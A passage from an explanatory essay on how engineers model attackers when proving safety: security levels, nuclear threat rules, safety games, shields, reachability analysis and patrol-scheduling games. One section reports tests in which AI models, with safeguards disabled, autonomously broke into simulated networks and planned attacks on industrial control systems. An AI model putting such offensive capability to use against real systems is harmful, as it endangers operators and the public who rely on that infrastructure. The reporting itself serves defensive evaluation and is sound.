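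They then tested the top attacker for the same class, limited to the same device and the same single slot. In the early slots, it could switch the cooling on while the engine was still cold, a possibility the first attack had missed. This pushed the temperature below zero and stopped the engine, but no alarm went off because the detection system only checked for overheating. Someone who lists attacks one at a time can easily make the same mistake as the alarm's designer, whereas listing what the attacker can touch depends less on thinking of every attack. However, the top attacker may be more powerful than any real attack in its class, and Lanotte and colleagues note that nobody can tell in advance by how much.

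ARIA's May 2026 funding call gives a short example of a complete attacker model. One suggested target is a verified server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to computers remotely. The attacker has no login and sends arbitrary bytes to the server. The server must either process any input as the protocol requires or reject it. Malformed input must never corrupt the server's memory, and nobody may get a session without authenticating as an authorised user.

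The attacker here can send any bytes, in any quantity, and can presumably observe whatever the server sends back. ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so the attacker may know everything about the design except the keys and passwords. The specification also covers timing, since it must hold for any interleaving of events inside the server. This is sensible because the regreSSHion bug of 2024, which ARIA cites, could give an outsider full control of a machine if a timeout interrupted the server at the wrong moment.

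The proof would assume that the cryptographic routines and the core of the operating system work correctly. The call also excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as leaks through power use. An attacker with a stolen key could log in without violating the specification. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of cyberattack costs don't depend on phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers, so even with flawless proofs, other defences would still have to prevent most of the damage.

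### Limits on skill and strength

Industrial standards tend to describe the attacker as a kind of person. IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems, and one of those to which IEC 61508 refers its readers. An operator divides the plant into zones and chooses a target security level for each:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaks the rules casually or by accident |
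| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills in industrial control and moderate motivation |
| 4 | The same, but with extensive resources and high motivation |

This is convenient for planning, because most managers have some idea whether they are worried about vandals or foreign intelligence services. But nobody can prove anything about every strategy available to a person with "moderate resources", so the standard instead attaches technical requirements to each level. At level 1, for example, people have to log in. At level 2 each person needs their own account, at level 3 anyone who connects from an untrusted network must give a second proof of identity, and at level 4 everyone must. An auditor can check whether a system meets these requirements, but the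 claim that they stop the attacker in the table rests on the judgement of the committee that wrote the standard.

US nuclear plants have to defend against a more concrete attacker, defined in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation called the design basis threat. The public text describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and who know which equipment to hit. They may arrive in several teams at several entrances, with automatic weapons, portable explosives and help from an insider. The regulation also covers vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the details of their weapons secret, presumably because a real group could use them to work out how many people it needs.

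NRC staff review intelligence about terrorist groups and recommend changes to the threat that plants must defend against, and the commissioners then vote on them. They base the threat on what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against, not on the worst attack imaginable. Under a separate rule from the 1960s, plants don't have to defend against enemies of the United States, such as a foreign army. In 2003, after the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to defend against a stronger threat. Congress then told the NRC to write a new regulation and to consider a list of dangers that included attack from the air. The NRC left deliberate crashes by large aircraft out of its 2007 regulation because it regarded them mainly as a matter for the government, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2009.

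Whether cost shaped the threat is disputed. The question is sensitive because a court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not weigh costs when it decides what adequate protection requires. In a March 2006 report on the 2003 revision, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC staff had changed some of their draft recommendations after the nuclear industry objected, for instance to certain weapons. NRC officials said that further analysis of the intelligence explained the changes. The auditors still thought the process made it look as though the NRC had fitted the threat to what the industry considered feasible to defend against. They also thought the commissioners lacked explicit criteria for what was reasonable.

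These findings don't prove that cost decided the matter, because staff could have received the objections and the better intelligence at the same time. The auditors' concern still seems justified, because if the assumed attacker is chosen to suit the available guards, their ability to defeat that attacker is poor evidence that the plant is safe. Some limit is unavoidable, since it would be unreasonable to make an electricity company fight an army. It would be clearer to estimate the threat first, then state which part of it the plant must handle and who is responsible for the rest.

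### How limits on skill go out of date

When IEC published its requirements for each security level in 2013, an attacker with general skills and few resources could not do much. Evidence from 2026 suggests that such an attacker can now do a great deal. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated small company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, and the model finished it in three of ten attempts.

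AISI then built harder ranges, and in December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). The network had stronger security controls, and its builders had not planted any way in. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

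The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public using the same models would not get the same results. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. However, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as having undergone threat modelling and a security design review, so the models found a way through even though people had already considered what an attacker might do there.

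Results on other tests are more mixed. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model on 226 challenges that use real systems. It solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but left 140 unsolved.

There is less evidence about industrial plants. A later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In October 2026 the company Frenos published tests of ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Three of the models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32% of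 attempts. The best foreign model that anyone can download and run succeeded in 36%, and the best American model of that kind in 5%.

Frenos sells industrial security products, so it benefits when operators are worried, and its results are hard to check because it withheld the models' names. The models also received information about their targets and only had to write plans, not carry them out. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and a better one might have raised the scores. If the results are even roughly right, models can now give an attacker with general skills much of the industrial control knowledge that IEC 62443 reserves for level 3.

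So far, real attackers seem to be using AI mainly to do familiar things faster. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Earlier that month, the centre's chief executive had said that the danger came from the scale at which attackers could now find and exploit old vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency still expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

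This pattern favours attacker models that limit access rather than skill. A proof that holds for any bytes sent to a server still holds when sophisticated attacks become affordable to more people. The 1983 Dolev–Yao model already gives the attacker unlimited skill, and only better ways of breaking the cryptography would make it too weak. But a security level defined by attacker skill can become inadequate even if the plant and the standard stay the same, because a 50-dollar attack may now achieve what used to take a team of specialists.

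Some limits on the attacker have to be about resources, and it helps to state these as numbers. Suppose a remote login for the reactor uses a random six-digit code that never changes. An attacker who can make *N* different guesses gets in with probability *N*/1,000,000. If the operator expects a human to try 1,000 codes, the risk is 0.1%. If an AI agent can try 100,000 before anyone notices, the risk is 10%. The formula still holds, and the operator can see that the assumed number of guesses is what needs revising.

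## Proving safety against every permitted attack

Once an engineer has listed the attacker's permitted moves, checking the specification becomes a two-player game, which computer scientists call a safety game. The attacker wins if the system ever enters a harmful state, and the defender wins otherwise.

The defender can lose such a game well before anything visibly goes wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car is undamaged until it goes over the edge, but it has to slow down long before that. Proving safety therefore requires finding the winning region, the set of states from which the defender can keep the system safe against every permitted attack. The worst-case guarantee holds if the system starts in that region and the defender never takes an action that could lead out of it.

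### Computing the winning region

The standard algorithm works backwards from the harmful states:

1. Start with every state that the specification allows.
2. Remove each state from which the attacker can force the system out of the remaining set in one step, whatever the defender does.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

The repetition is necessary because each removal can expose other states. A state that looked safe in the first round may lead only to states that the first round removed. If *W*₀ is the set of allowed states, each round computes

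*Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ where some defender action keeps the system in Wᵢ for every attacker move.*

The process must stop because there are finitely many states. Every remaining state has at least one action whose outcomes are all remaining states, so the defender can win by always choosing such an action. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) presents the same calculation from the attacker's side, starting with the harmful states and adding to them until the set stops growing.

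*Games on Graphs* (2024) proves that the attacker has a strategy that beats every defence from any state outside the winning region, assuming that the two players take turns and both see the whole state. If the algorithm removes the plant's starting state, the engineer has therefore found an actual attack, not merely failed to find a proof. The calculation is quick for a given number of states. Fijalkow (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on these games, describes a linear-time algorithm as the book's most fundamental result. However, the number of states can be enormous.

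### A tank with a slow valve

In an example small enough to work by hand, a tank's level ranges from 0 to 10 units. In each step, the attacker sets the inflow at 0, 1, 2 or 3 units, and the defender drains up to 2. The defender can also order a valve to shut off the inflow, but the valve is slow, so the attacker keeps control of the inflow for two more steps after the order. Overflow is harmful, but the tank can safely run dry.

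Draining as much as possible never hurts the defender, so the only real decision is when to order isolation. With the drain fully open, the level rises by at most one unit per step. A state consists of the level and the status of the valve, which gives 33 states in all:

| Status of the inflow | Levels removed in round 1 | Levels removed in round 2 | Winning region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, no order yet | 10 | 9 | 0 to 8 |
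| Isolation ordered, one more step of inflow | 10 | None | 0 to 9 |
| Isolated | None | None | 0 to 10 |

Round 1 removes every state in which the tank is full and the attacker can still send 3 units, because the level would reach 11. Round 2 removes the state in which the level is 9 and the defender has not yet ordered isolation. From that state, the attacker can send 3 units and fill the tank to 10. The inflow then stays open if the defender waited, or continues for one more step if the defender ordered isolation. Level 9 is therefore unsafe here, because either choice can lead to a state that round 1 removed.

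The algorithm keeps level 8 because ordering isolation there leads at worst to level 9 with one step of inflow left, and then to level 10 with the inflow closed. A third round removes nothing, so the algorithm stops. The defender can safely wait at level 7, since the next reading will be 8 at most, but must order isolation by level 8.

Now suppose the defender orders isolation at 9 instead. The tank overflows only if the inflow is 3 in both remaining steps. If all four inflows are equally likely, the probability of overflow is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. A tester who tried the rule 20 times with random inflows would have about a 28% chance of seeing no overflow. An attacker who chooses the inflows can send 3 units in both steps and overflow the tank every time.

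### Why the order of the claims matters

A worst-case guarantee needs one defence that works against every attack. It is not enough for each attack to have some defence, because there may still be no single defence that works against all of them. This can happen, for example, if the operator also requires that the defender never isolate the inflow when waiting another step would have been safe.

At level 8, waiting is unsafe only if the next three inflows are all 3. With random inflows that happens once in 64 times. For every sequence of inflows, then, there is a perfectly timed order that prevents the overflow and avoids a needless isolation. But a real controller at level 8 doesn't know which sequence is coming. If it waits, it may lose the tank, and if it acts, it will probably have acted needlessly. No single rule meets both requirements, so a verifier who proved the weaker claim would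 approve a specification that no controller can satisfy. (An attacker can also push the level to 8 just to force an isolation, which is a separate problem.)

The order of moves also matters within a single step. Suppose the defender must hold the level at exactly 5 while the attacker picks an inflow between 0 and 2. A defender who sees the inflow first can drain the same amount, but one who must set the drain first will fail as soon as the attacker picks an inflow that doesn't match it. The modeller has to decide from the hardware which order is realistic, and if in doubt, it is safer to let the attacker move second.

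### Turning the winning region into a gatekeeper

Alshiekh and colleagues use the winning region to build a gatekeeper, which they call a shield. They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and may try something dangerous. One version of the shield gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from. The other replaces the program's chosen action only if that action could lead out of the winning region. In both versions, the guarantee does not depend on how the program learns or how well.

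One example is a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litres a second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. These rules produce a game with 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second, with nothing flowing out, could add 6 litres and fill the tank. When the level is low, the shield opens the valve early enough that the tank can't run dry.

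Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some behaviour that the model permits could then lead to harm. This suits operators who want few interruptions, but it also lets the program go right up to the edge of the winning region, where even a small error in the model could matter.

The defender wins the game if the water behaves in a way that the model rules out. This rule is sensible for computing a shield, because otherwise an impossible event could make every state unwinnable. For security, however, it means that an attacker who finds a move outside the model loses the game, even if the attack would work on the real system.

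### Continuous motion and bounded disturbances

Real tanks fill continuously, so they have infinitely many states and nobody can remove them one at a time. Control engineers instead use a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute a safety margin for every state.

Suppose the defender has ordered isolation and the valve will close in *s* minutes. The attacker sends in *d* units a minute, up to 3, and the defender drains *u* units a minute, up to 2. If both play as well as they can, the level *x* rises by one unit a minute until the valve closes. The gap that is left below the brim is then

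*V(x, s) = 10 − x − s.*

With two minutes to go, the margin is negative for every level above 8, which matches the answer for the tank with separate steps.

For most systems nobody can write *V* down directly, and a computer has to find it by solving an equation. In its simplest form, for the tank, the equation is

*∂V/∂s = maxᵤ min_d (∂V/∂x)(d − u).*

The defender chooses *u* to maximize the margin, and the attacker chooses *d* to minimize it. The margin shrinks by one unit for each unit of water, so ∂*V*/∂*x* is −1 and the right-hand side is 2 − 3 = −1. Each extra minute of delay therefore reduces the margin by one unit, which matches the formula for *V*.

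The states with a negative margin make up the backward reachable tube. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines it as the states from which the system will fail under some worst-case disturbance, whatever the controller does. For states outside the tube, the same calculation yields a control policy that keeps the system safe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) distinguishes the tube from a reachable set, which includes only states that lead to failure at the exact end of the period. The tube is the right choice against an attacker, who could make the tank overflow in the first minute and let the level fall again before the end of the second minute.

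These games must also specify what each player knows at each instant. Usually, the attacker can respond to what the defender is doing now but not to what the defender will do later. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) expresses this as a rule that the system's path up to any moment may depend only on the control signal up to that moment. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that this gives the attacker an instantaneous information advantage, which makes the result conservative. In the tank example, the advantage doesn't help the attacker, because draining fully is the best reply to every inflow.

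The tank also behaves differently once its valve closes. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the method to systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes. The controller chooses some switches, and the system forces others. In the tank, the order to isolate is a switch the controller chooses, and the valve's closing two minutes later is a forced one.

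A barrier certificate offers a way to prove safety without solving the game. The reactor's barrier function was negative or zero in every starting state and positive in every harmful one. With an attacker present, the certificate also has to meet this condition:

*In every state, the defender has an action that stops the function from rising, whatever disturbance the attacker chooses within the stated bounds.*

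The function *B* = *x* + *s* − 10 works for the tank after an order to isolate. The time left, *s*, falls by one minute every minute, so *B* changes at a rate of *d* − *u* − 1. With the drain fully open, the rate is *d* − 3, which is never positive. If the defender gives the order at level 8, *B* starts at 0 and can't rise, so the level can't pass 10 before the valve closes.

The certificate depends on the bound on the disturbance. If the attacker can raise the inflow to 3.5 units a minute, *B* can rise by half a unit a minute and the certificate fails. The defender would then have to order isolation by level 7.

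A certificate may also be more cautious than it needs to be. The function *x* + 2*s* − 10 passes the same test but would require an order by level 6. Failing to find a certificate doesn't prove that the attacker can win. An exact solution of the game is more informative in both respects, though a certificate is usually easier to check.

### Opponents who control the timing

In *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bohrer and Platzer (2021) have people write the proof and a computer check it. They describe the system as a hybrid game, in which the players choose actions and the physics runs continuously between their choices. The defender is called Angel and the attacker Demon. Since Demon may do anything the rules allow, a proof that Angel wins also proves security against an adversary with those powers.

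In one of their examples, a car has to stop before an obstacle. Demon decides how long the car must wait before it can choose a new acceleration, up to a limit of *T* seconds. If the car travels at speed *v* and can brake at a rate *B*, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*B* to stop. Before allowing an acceleration *a*, the controller checks that the car could still stop after the longest possible wait:

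*(v + aT)²/2B ≤ D − vT − aT²/2,*

where *D* is the distance to the obstacle.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from an obstacle. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and its controller is considering accelerating at 2 metres per second squared until the next decision. If that decision comes after half a second, the car needs 17.35 metres to accelerate and then brake to a stop, so it avoids the obstacle. If Demon delays the decision for a full second, the car needs 25.4 metres and hits the obstacle. The controller therefore must not accelerate, even though the attacker does not interfere with the brakes or engine.

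Bohrer and Platzer extend this to a car whose accelerations come from an untrusted program. If a proposed acceleration passes the check, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car brakes. The proof covers both cases and does not depend on how the program chooses its proposals. This is the same gatekeeper design, except that the check uses a formula instead of a table of states.

In another example, a vehicle has to get close to a destination without passing it, and Demon again decides how long each movement lasts. The controller sets the speed so that the vehicle would reach the destination only if the movement lasted the maximum time, so it can't overshoot. But if Demon could cut every movement to zero, the vehicle would never move. The proof of arrival therefore assumes that each movement lasts at least half the maximum time. Each movement then covers at least half the remaining distance, so seven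 movements bring the vehicle from 10 metres away to within 8 centimetres.

Bohrer and Platzer proved safety without this assumption and used it only to prove arrival. This separation seems worth copying, because an attacker who can stall the system may then delay the work but can't cause a collision.

To evaluate their proof language, Kaisar, they applied it to seven driving models and compared it with Bellerophon, the language of an existing theorem prover. Three of the models came from earlier work, and they derived the other four from the simplest of those. The table gives the length of the model and proof together for the first four of this series:

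| Driving model | Lines in Bellerophon | Lines in Kaisar |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line driving | 15 | 7 |
| With a check on an untrusted controller | 42 | 10 |
| With a loop that runs for a set time | 39 | 9 |
| With a destination to reach safely | 28 | 15 |

The fifth model gave Demon the power to disturb the vehicle's movements. In Kaisar, this required changing two lines of the model and three lines of the proof. In the Bellerophon version, only 2 of the 29 lines were new. Attacker models go out of date, so it is encouraging that a new power can be added to an old proof with so few changes. However, both the new power and the model were simple. The two most realistic studies, of vehicles that steer along curves, took 88 and 294 lines in Bellerophon. Kaisar shortened the first but not the second, where 138 lines of the Kaisar version were needed to specify which facts the checker should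 use.

Line counts are a rough measure of effort, as Bohrer and Platzer acknowledge, and they don't measure security. Nobody attacked a real vehicle in these studies. The logic also assumes that both players see everything and that Angel's strategy is not random. As with the shield, if Demon breaks one of the model's assumptions, Angel wins immediately.

### When chance and an attacker both act

In many systems, some events are random and an attacker controls others. A stochastic game models both. In each step, the defender and the attacker choose their actions, and the model then gives the probability of each possible next state.

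Suppose the tank's valve takes two steps to close with probability 0.9 and three steps with probability 0.1, and the attacker can't influence which. If the defender orders isolation at level 8, an attacker who always sends 3 units causes an overflow whenever the valve is slow. The defence therefore guarantees safety with probability 0.9 against the attacker. If the inflow were random, an overflow would need a slow valve and three inflows of 3 in a row, which has probability 1/640, but that figure doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the inflow.

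In general, the best probability that a defence can guarantee is

*p = max over defences, min over attacks, of the probability that the specification holds.*

No permitted attack can push the probability below *p*. The figure accounts for chance events in the plant, such as the slow valve, and any random choices the defender makes. It does not include the probability of an attack, so nobody has to estimate that.

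The specification should state the period that *p* covers, because an attacker may be able to try again. If the attacker can force ten isolations, and the valve's delays are independent, the tank has about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. In this example, an order at level 7 is safe even with a slow valve, so the defender can raise the guaranteed probability to 1 by acting one level earlier.

*Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu and Clark, 2019) computes such guarantees for an attacker who tampers with a system's control signals. The defender commits to a policy first and the attacker studies it before responding, an arrangement known as a Stackelberg game. Randomizing can help the defender because the two act at the same time in each step, so the attacker knows the probability of each defensive action but not which one the defender has picked.

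Their example is a robot that has to move one place to the right. It doesn't quite work as described, because an attacker who always chooses "stay" holds the robot still whatever the controller does. A small change fixes this. Suppose the controller sends the order to move on one of two radio channels, and the attacker can jam only one channel at a time. If the controller always uses the same channel, the attacker jams it and the robot never moves. If the controller picks a channel by coin toss each time, the order gets through half the time, and the chance of ten failures in a row is less than one in a thousand.

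Niu and Clark tested their method on a simulated delivery drone. The drone had to visit three destinations in order, return home and avoid obstacles on a grid of 400 squares. The attacker could add a false signal up to two-thirds as strong as the controller's own. They compared a policy that allowed for the attacker with one that ignored the attacker, starting from eight different places:

| Starting place | Probability of success, attacker considered | Probability of success, attacker ignored |
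|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| A typical one | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Worst of the eight | 0.49 | 0.17 |

On average, the policy that accounted for the attacker raised the probability of success by 91% relative to the policy that did not, but from the worst starting place the drone still fails more than half the time. A worst-case calculation finds the best guarantee available. If that guarantee is too weak, the operator needs a stronger controller or a different route. The figures also hold only for the grid model, and the model's probabilities are estimates because Niu and Clark built it by simulating the drone's movements with a method they call heuristic.

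Some tools let the user choose how much risk to accept. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that computes the risk of every action in every state and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a set threshold. In a test where a program's character could slip into lava by chance, the thresholds were 1% and 0.1%, and a few accidents still happened during training. In a second test, the shield assumed an adversary and the threshold was zero. This difference seems reasonable, because a small nonzero threshold makes sense for accidents that happen at a known rate, but an attacker will look for the states where the shield tolerates some risk.

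Stochastic games can also help when a defender lacks the resources to run every defence at once. In *A Moving-Horizon Hybrid Stochastic Game for Secure Control of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2017) use one to switch at random among combinations of controllers and attack detectors. Their first algorithm gives an upper limit on the expected cost that any attack on a given list can cause. They state that the system's performance is not guaranteed against attacks outside the list.

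In one simulation, the list contained attacks that replayed sensor data from 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds earlier, but the actual delay was 25 seconds. Switching was still more efficient than always using the controller that was best at detecting replays, and it detected the attack almost as often. This is some evidence that a list doesn't need to contain every value in a range, but it gives no reason to expect the same result against a different kind of attack.

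### When no defence meets the whole specification

Sometimes the starting state lies outside the winning region and the defender has to act anyway. If the tank is at level 9 with the inflow open, an attacker can make it overflow whatever the defender does. But giving an order immediately limits the spill to one unit, while waiting another step could allow two. Minimum-violation synthesis looks for the strategy that breaks the specification as little as possible, according to weights the designer chooses.

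*Minimum Violation Control Synthesis on Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks* (Niu, Fu and Clark, 2018) describes a simulated robot with four tasks worth 50, 20, 20 and 10 points. The tasks involved visiting two laboratories, a classroom and a lounge in various orders while avoiding obstacles. The attacker could block every way out of one laboratory. A robot that ignored the attacker tried to complete all four tasks, got stuck in that laboratory and completed only the 10-point task. A robot that accounted for the attacker gave up on that laboratory and completed two tasks worth a total of 30 points.

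The search method that Niu and colleagues use may miss the best strategy, but the expected reward they compute is still correct for the strategy it finds. They also varied how well the attacker could observe the robot's strategy. The robot's expected reward rose as the attacker's observations got worse, so a designer who assumes a perfect observer is being cautious.

Niu and Clark's second drone study shows why the priorities need to be set carefully. The drone had to patrol three regions in a fixed order indefinitely while avoiding obstacles, which it couldn't always do under attack. Each violation added 20 to the cost. The policy that accounted for the attacker had an average cost of 23.90, compared with 40.52 for the policy that did not. This is a 41% reduction, although Niu and Clark report 28.67%.

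The better policy still averages more than one violation per circuit, partly because the method first maximises the chance of completing the patrol and only then minimises violations. That order may suit a cheap drone on an important mission. The operator of a reactor or a tank would want to put safety first and pursue production only as far as safety allows.

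## Using what is known of the attacker's goals

A worst-case guarantee treats the attacker as someone who wants whatever hurts the defender most. Real attackers usually want something more specific. A gang that encrypts a hospital's files wants a ransom, and a poacher wants animals. If the defender knows the goal, a proof needs to cover only the attacks that serve it:

*For every strategy in the set A that is best for an attacker with these goals, the specification holds.*

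This claim is weaker, so more defences can meet it. A defender with few resources can often cut expected losses by concentrating on the likely attacks. But the guarantee now depends on what the attacker wants as well as on the list of permitted moves.

### A guard's random schedule

Suppose one guard can cover only one of two sites each day. The defender loses 10 if an attack succeeds at site A and 4 if one succeeds at site B, and an attack on the guarded site fails. The attacker has watched the guard for months and will strike once. If the guard always stands at A, the attacker goes to B and the defender loses 4. If the guard always stands at B, the defender loses 10.

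The defender can do better with a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the guard is at A with probability *p*, the expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) from an attack on A and 4*p* from an attack on B. When *p* is 5/7, the expected loss is about 2.86 whichever site the attacker chooses. Any other value of *p* raises the expected loss from one of the two attacks.

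As in Niu and Clark's Stackelberg game, the attacker knows the probabilities but not where the guard will be on a given day. An attacker who learns each day's draw, perhaps from a colleague with access to the roster, can always go to the unguarded site. The expected loss is then 5/7 × 4 + 2/7 × 10, or about 5.71, which is worse than leaving the guard at A permanently. The random schedule is better only if the chance of such a leak is below 40%.

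### When the attacker prefers a different target

Now suppose the attacker values site A at only 1 and site B at 4, perhaps because B holds goods that are easy to sell. The defender's losses are the same as before. The attacker expects to gain 1 − *p* at A and 4*p* at B, so prefers B whenever *p* is above 20%. The defender can therefore put the guard at A just over 20% of the time and at B the rest of the time. The attacker still chooses B, usually meets the guard, and causes an expected loss of only about 0.8.

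If the defender is wrong about the attacker's goals and the attacker strikes A, the expected loss is about 8. If the attacker either prefers B or wants to do as much damage as possible, the new schedule gives a lower average loss than the 5/7 schedule when the defender is more than about 71% sure that the attacker prefers B. A defender who can't tolerate a loss of 8 may still reject the new schedule.

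The improvement also requires an attacker who has seen the schedule. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate concerns about whether the Stackelberg model is always appropriate. If the attacker can't observe the guard, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. This example has only one, in which the guard is at A 20% of the time, the attacker chooses A with probability 2/7, and the expected loss is again 2.86. Knowing the attacker's preference therefore helps the defender here only if the attacker sees the schedule and is drawn to B.

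At exactly 20%, the attacker would gain equally from either site. The standard solution, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker then picks the site better for the defender. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that if the attacker's payoffs are fixed and the defender's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one, either the defender's best commitment involves no randomizing or the attacker has an equally good reply that is worse for the defender. Zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, are an exception, so the 5/7 schedule doesn't have this problem.

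Moving slightly past the tie is enough against an attacker who calculates perfectly. But with the guard at A 21% of the time, the attacker expects 0.84 from B and 0.79 from A. An attacker who misjudged the difference by 0.05 could choose A, which would raise the defender's expected loss from 0.84 to 7.9. Bulinski and colleagues therefore recommend robust methods. One assumes that the attacker will choose whichever option is worst for the defender among those within a stated margin of the attacker's best. With a margin of 0.5, the guard has to be at A just over 30% of the time, and the expected loss rises to about 1.2.

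### Attackers who choose imperfectly

Researchers also model mistakes directly. In a common version of the quantal response model, an attacker who expects to gain *uᵢ* from target *i* chooses it with probability

*exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ).*

When λ is zero, the attacker picks at random. As λ grows, the attacker chooses the best target more and more reliably. With λ = 2 in the two-site example, the best schedule puts the guard at A about 44% of the time:

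| Time the guard spends at A | Loss if the attacker prefers B and chooses perfectly | Loss if the attacker prefers B but makes mistakes (λ = 2) | Loss if the attacker wants the most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 20% | 0.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| 44% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| 71% (5/7) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The schedule that is best against an attacker who always chooses optimally does badly against one who has the same goals but makes mistakes. The 44% schedule is a reasonable compromise if the model is roughly right. But the defender has to estimate λ from the behaviour of similar attackers, and the resulting attack probabilities are forecasts. These forecasts do change when the defence changes, unlike the threat figures that Brown and Cox criticised.

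### Security games in the field

Several American agencies have used Stackelberg games to schedule patrols. In *AI for Social Impact*, Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) review twelve years of these systems, which they helped to build. The first, ARMOR, began work at Los Angeles airport in 2007. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), it randomizes the checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of police dogs in the terminals. Airport safety experts estimated how much each target was worth to the attacker and to the defender, based ultimately on how many people an attack might kill.

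Attacks on airports are so rare that nobody could measure whether ARMOR prevented any. Police seizures of guns and drugs did increase significantly, and the police kept using the system for ten years. This is some evidence that the patrols became more effective, but other things may have changed at the same time, and smugglers don't necessarily respond to patrols as terrorists would.

The US Coast Guard uses a similar system, PROTECT, to schedule patrols in ports and escorts for ferries. An evaluation of PROTECT found that the crews' actual movements had become less predictable, as the method requires. The Coast Guard also reported more illicit activity in the port, although it had no additional resources. This could mean that patrols were noticing more, but it doesn't show how a terrorist would respond.

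Fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro was a better test because it happens every day. The first schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. The researchers rebuilt the model to allow for interruptions and compared its patrols with the usual ones over 21 days in 2013. The new patrols caught significantly more evaders. The trial compared both methods directly, so it is stronger evidence than the seizures at the airport. But three weeks gave passengers little time to learn the new pattern, and a schedule that deterred people might catch fewer evaders.

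Poaching provides more data. Rangers at Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda remove more than a thousand snares a year. PAWS, a system for planning anti-poaching patrols, divides a park into one-kilometre squares and predicts where poachers will go. Its early versions scored each square by a weighted sum of features such as animal density, slope and past patrols. This worked only partly in Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda, because the records contained few cases of poaching and rangers sometimes miss snares. A later version made better predictions by training separate models for different levels of patrol effort and combining them.

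In a first field test, rangers visited two rarely patrolled areas that the system had marked as hotspots. They found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91% of past months. In an eight-month test of 27 areas, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre where the system predicted a high threat as where it predicted a low one. These results are good evidence that the system can find snares, but they don't establish whether poaching declined or how quickly poachers moved elsewhere once rangers appeared, both of which a defender would need to know to have a guarantee.

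### Deriving attack probabilities from goals

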